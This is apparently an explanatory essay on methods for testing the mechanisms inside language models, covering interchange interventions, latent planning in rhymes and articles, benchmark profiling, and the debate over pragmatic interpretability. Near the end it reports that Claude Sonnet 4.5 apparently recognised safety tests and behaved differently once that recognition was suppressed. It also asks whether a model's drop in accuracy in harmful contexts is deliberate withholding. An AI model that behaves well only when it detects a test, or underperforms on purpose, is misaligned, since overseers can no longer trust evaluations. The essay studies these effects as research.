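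We use distributed alignment search on other prompts to find the site, and then make one swap for each of the 200 test prompts. In half of the swaps, the source puts Beth two rungs above Ann, and the answer should change. In the other half, it puts her two rungs below, and the answer should stay the same. (For prompts with "shorter", we reverse the directions.) We then repeat everything in a new wording: "On the door frame, Ann's mark is above Beth's, and Beth's is above Cara's." Without any intervention, the model answers 98% of the questions correctly in both wordings. The swaps give these results:

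| Site and wording | Answer changes when it should | Answer stays correct when it should | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen site, original wording | 84 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 91% |
| Chosen site, new wording | 10 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 54% |
| Random sites, either wording | 2 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 50% |

A random site scores 50% even though swapping there has no effect, because half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. Its two apparent successes are on prompts that the model already got wrong before the swap. A score of 54% is therefore only slightly above the baseline, and the first column shows the difference between the wordings better than the overall score does.

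We can conclude that, when the prompt compares three people using "X is taller than Y" or "X is shorter than Y", the model's answer usually depends on a state that acts like Beth's rung. The shortcut alone can't explain this, because it predicts no change in the 84 swaps that changed the answer. We should also remove the state and check that accuracy falls, since a swap can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Even then, we wouldn't know how the model computes the rung, why 16 swaps failed, or whether a third procedure predicts the same swaps.

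We can't tell whether the model uses the ladder in the new wording. It may store the rung at another site or in another form, or it may use the shortcut. To find out, we could search for a site again using half of the new prompts and test it on the other half. If a second site gave a high IIA, the model would probably be using the same procedure in a different place. Until then, saying that "the model performs transitive inference" (the usual name for this kind of reasoning) would go beyond the evidence, even with 98% correct answers in both wordings.

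The last step needs harder questions, because four mistakes in 200 are too few to show a pattern. Suppose the states for neighbouring rungs lie closer together near the bottom of a long ladder. We would then predict that the model confuses the two shortest people in a chain of ten more often than the two tallest. If it does, we have evidence for the ladder account from runs without any intervention. If its mistakes are elsewhere, the ladder account is wrong or incomplete for long chains, even if IIA was high for short ones.

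### Does a model plan the word it will write?

Research on planning comes closest to this design. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning a model does without writing it out. A representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next in any case. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a related distinction between positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme and positions where replacing the model's internal state changes that rhyme.

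Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where "an" was correct. In a related task, some smaller models correctly calculated that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog", which showed that failures didn't have to come from missing knowledge.

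A program then selected the features for the planned word by a fixed rule. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where a model had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to choose it. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effects shrank when the researchers froze all the other features, so the features for the planned word seem to act partly through others that promote "an". The interventions had almost no effect for "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without a plan.

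Rhyming couplets gave a different result. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it, the researchers took second lines written with and without the intervention, removed the last word, and had the altered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written with the intervention didn't lead up to that rhyme any better. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues had found that a "rabbit" feature also shaped the words before the rhyme in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Checking only whether the lines rhymed would have missed this difference.

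Results also vary with the model and the tool. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in each of two models of similar size. In Gemma2 9B, the feature is also active at the line break, and changing it there can change the rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature isn't active at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the Haiku experiment on open models and found that the size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders. A joint test that relies on transcoder features should therefore use more than one transcoder where possible, and compare the directions of effects as well as their sizes.

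### What does a benchmark score depend on?

Other researchers have started from the scores. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, defined ten abilities, such as deductive and quantitative reasoning, and generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They estimated how much each weight in a model mattered for one set of questions, using the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the error. They then set the most important 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and tested the model on ten published benchmarks. If P is its original accuracy, P′ its accuracy afterwards, and P₀ the accuracy of guessing, the score for that ability is

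Ability Impact Score = (P − P′) / (P − P₀).

GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, has open answers, so P₀ is zero. Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.3% to 74.2%, a score of 0.04. Removing the weights for factual knowledge had a larger effect. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks combine several abilities and that their labels describe these mixtures poorly.

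This method covers many questions, but it defines an "ability" only as a set of weights that matters for one set of questions. Ten experts matched sample questions to the intended ability 92% of the time, which supports the choice of questions but not the choice of weights. A low score for deduction might mean that LogiQA requires little of it, or that the remaining weights can still perform it. The method also doesn't trace intermediate results, so it can suggest where a label is misleading but can't identify the procedure the model uses.

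Habibi and colleagues came closer with their two small models that write database queries, one trained with descriptions of the databases and one without. They replaced a column name in the description, for example "price" with "cost", and checked each prompt against three conditions. The change had to affect the model's preference between the two names. Restoring the original activation at that word in a single layer had to undo at least 90% of the effect. The layer that most often worked for other prompts also had to work for this one. The model trained with descriptions passed on 76 of 100 prompts, and the other on 59.

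The researchers present this 17-point gap as an improvement on accuracy, because the two models differed by only about 6 points in how many table and column names they got right. But the models differed by 22 points on the stricter count of complete queries, which separated them better than the internal test did. A model trained without any descriptions also passed the internal test 59% of the time, whereas a severe test would have failed it on nearly every prompt. The rules show only that a model reacts to a word in a consistent place, not that it uses the word to look up a name. Habibi and colleagues themselves call for control tasks in which the true mechanism is known.

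Internal evidence can also explain a score that is too low. In a preliminary study described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each of which had two possible answers. When each question followed a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The first score shows that the model could answer the questions, but neither score shows why accuracy fell.

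The researchers compared three explanations for the model's lower accuracy in a harmful context. The first was that the context changed which answer the model represented as correct, but its "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The second was that a late step reversed the choice. In that case, the attention heads that normally select the answer should still have attended to the right option, but often they didn't. The third was that refusal features interfered with these heads. Suppressing a single feature, which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, restored accuracy to 93%.

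The study shows that a model can score low even when it has the relevant knowledge. It is less clear whether the model withholds answers strategically. If it had worked out the right answer and deliberately given the other one, it would have scored close to zero, but the mechanism the researchers describe mostly makes its choice less reliable. Part of that mechanism also remains unexplained, because suppressing the "harm detection" features on the right option didn't reliably restore the right answer.

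### What makes such tests hard to run

Each height question requires one short answer, but a reasoning model's solution can be 10,000 tokens long. At two hours per graph, reading one for each token would take 20,000 hours. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which tokens to study, such as those that state an intermediate result, and test the links between them by editing the text.

When a model's weights are closed, only its developer can make the swaps. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original rhyming result end to end, because both the model and its transcoder are proprietary. Open models only partly solve this problem. According to Hanna and Ameisen, there are few open transcoders for large models, and their own circuit analysis covers models only up to 14 billion parameters. A developer could let outsiders choose the rival procedures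 and the test prompts, and then run the interventions for them.

Labelling features takes time, and the labels can be wrong. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, two features with the same apparent meaning can be active on a prompt although only one affects the answer. Information about which later features each one influences made another model modestly better at predicting which one mattered. Grouping features automatically is promising on simple prompts. Using a graph for the Dallas question that people had already labelled, Birardi and Paulo compared a program's groups with the human ones by trying to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the program's groups and 38 with the human ones.

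Selecting only successful cases can distort even a careful study. Hanna and Ameisen changed rhymes only in couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly. They acknowledge that this inflated a comparison figure, the nearly 100% accuracy on the original rhyme. This is why we included the four wrong answers in the height example. A study should also count prompts on which the tracing failed, since leaving them out would make the mechanism seem more common than it is.

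Researchers haven't agreed on a minimum IIA or effect size. Habibi and colleagues found a gap of 10 to 20 points at every threshold they tried, which supports the comparison but doesn't establish what counts as a pass. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single score because a circuit with strong evidence from one model can get the same total as a circuit with moderate evidence from two model families, even though their weaknesses differ. For the height example, this means reporting 91%, 54% and 50% separately, along with the range of prompts.

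### Should researchers still try to reverse-engineer models?

Some researchers have changed their aims because of obstacles like these. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it no longer pursues complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries simple methods first. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk published that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

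The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It reduced their reconstruction error, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let researchers do. The results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

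Its main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this recognition. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better.

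AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work have produced no insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. The harm study and the work on planning are hard to reconcile with that claim, although both concern narrow tasks. The article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view and hoped in 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

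Others object that the pragmatic approach could discourage important science. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that a tool that answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language can be useful even if nobody can trace its explanation to particular activations, but that its usefulness doesn't show that anyone understands the model.

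A steering vector that raises a model's score on logic puzzles wouldn't show which procedure the model uses to solve them. But to find out whether a model places Beth on a ladder, we only need to identify one variable, what determines it and what it affects, rather than reverse-engineer the entire network. Google DeepMind's team also accepts this kind of work, since its examples of good tasks include using a claim about a mechanism to predict what an intervention will do. It is harder to decide whether to fund the search for mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet, for which there is no prediction to test.
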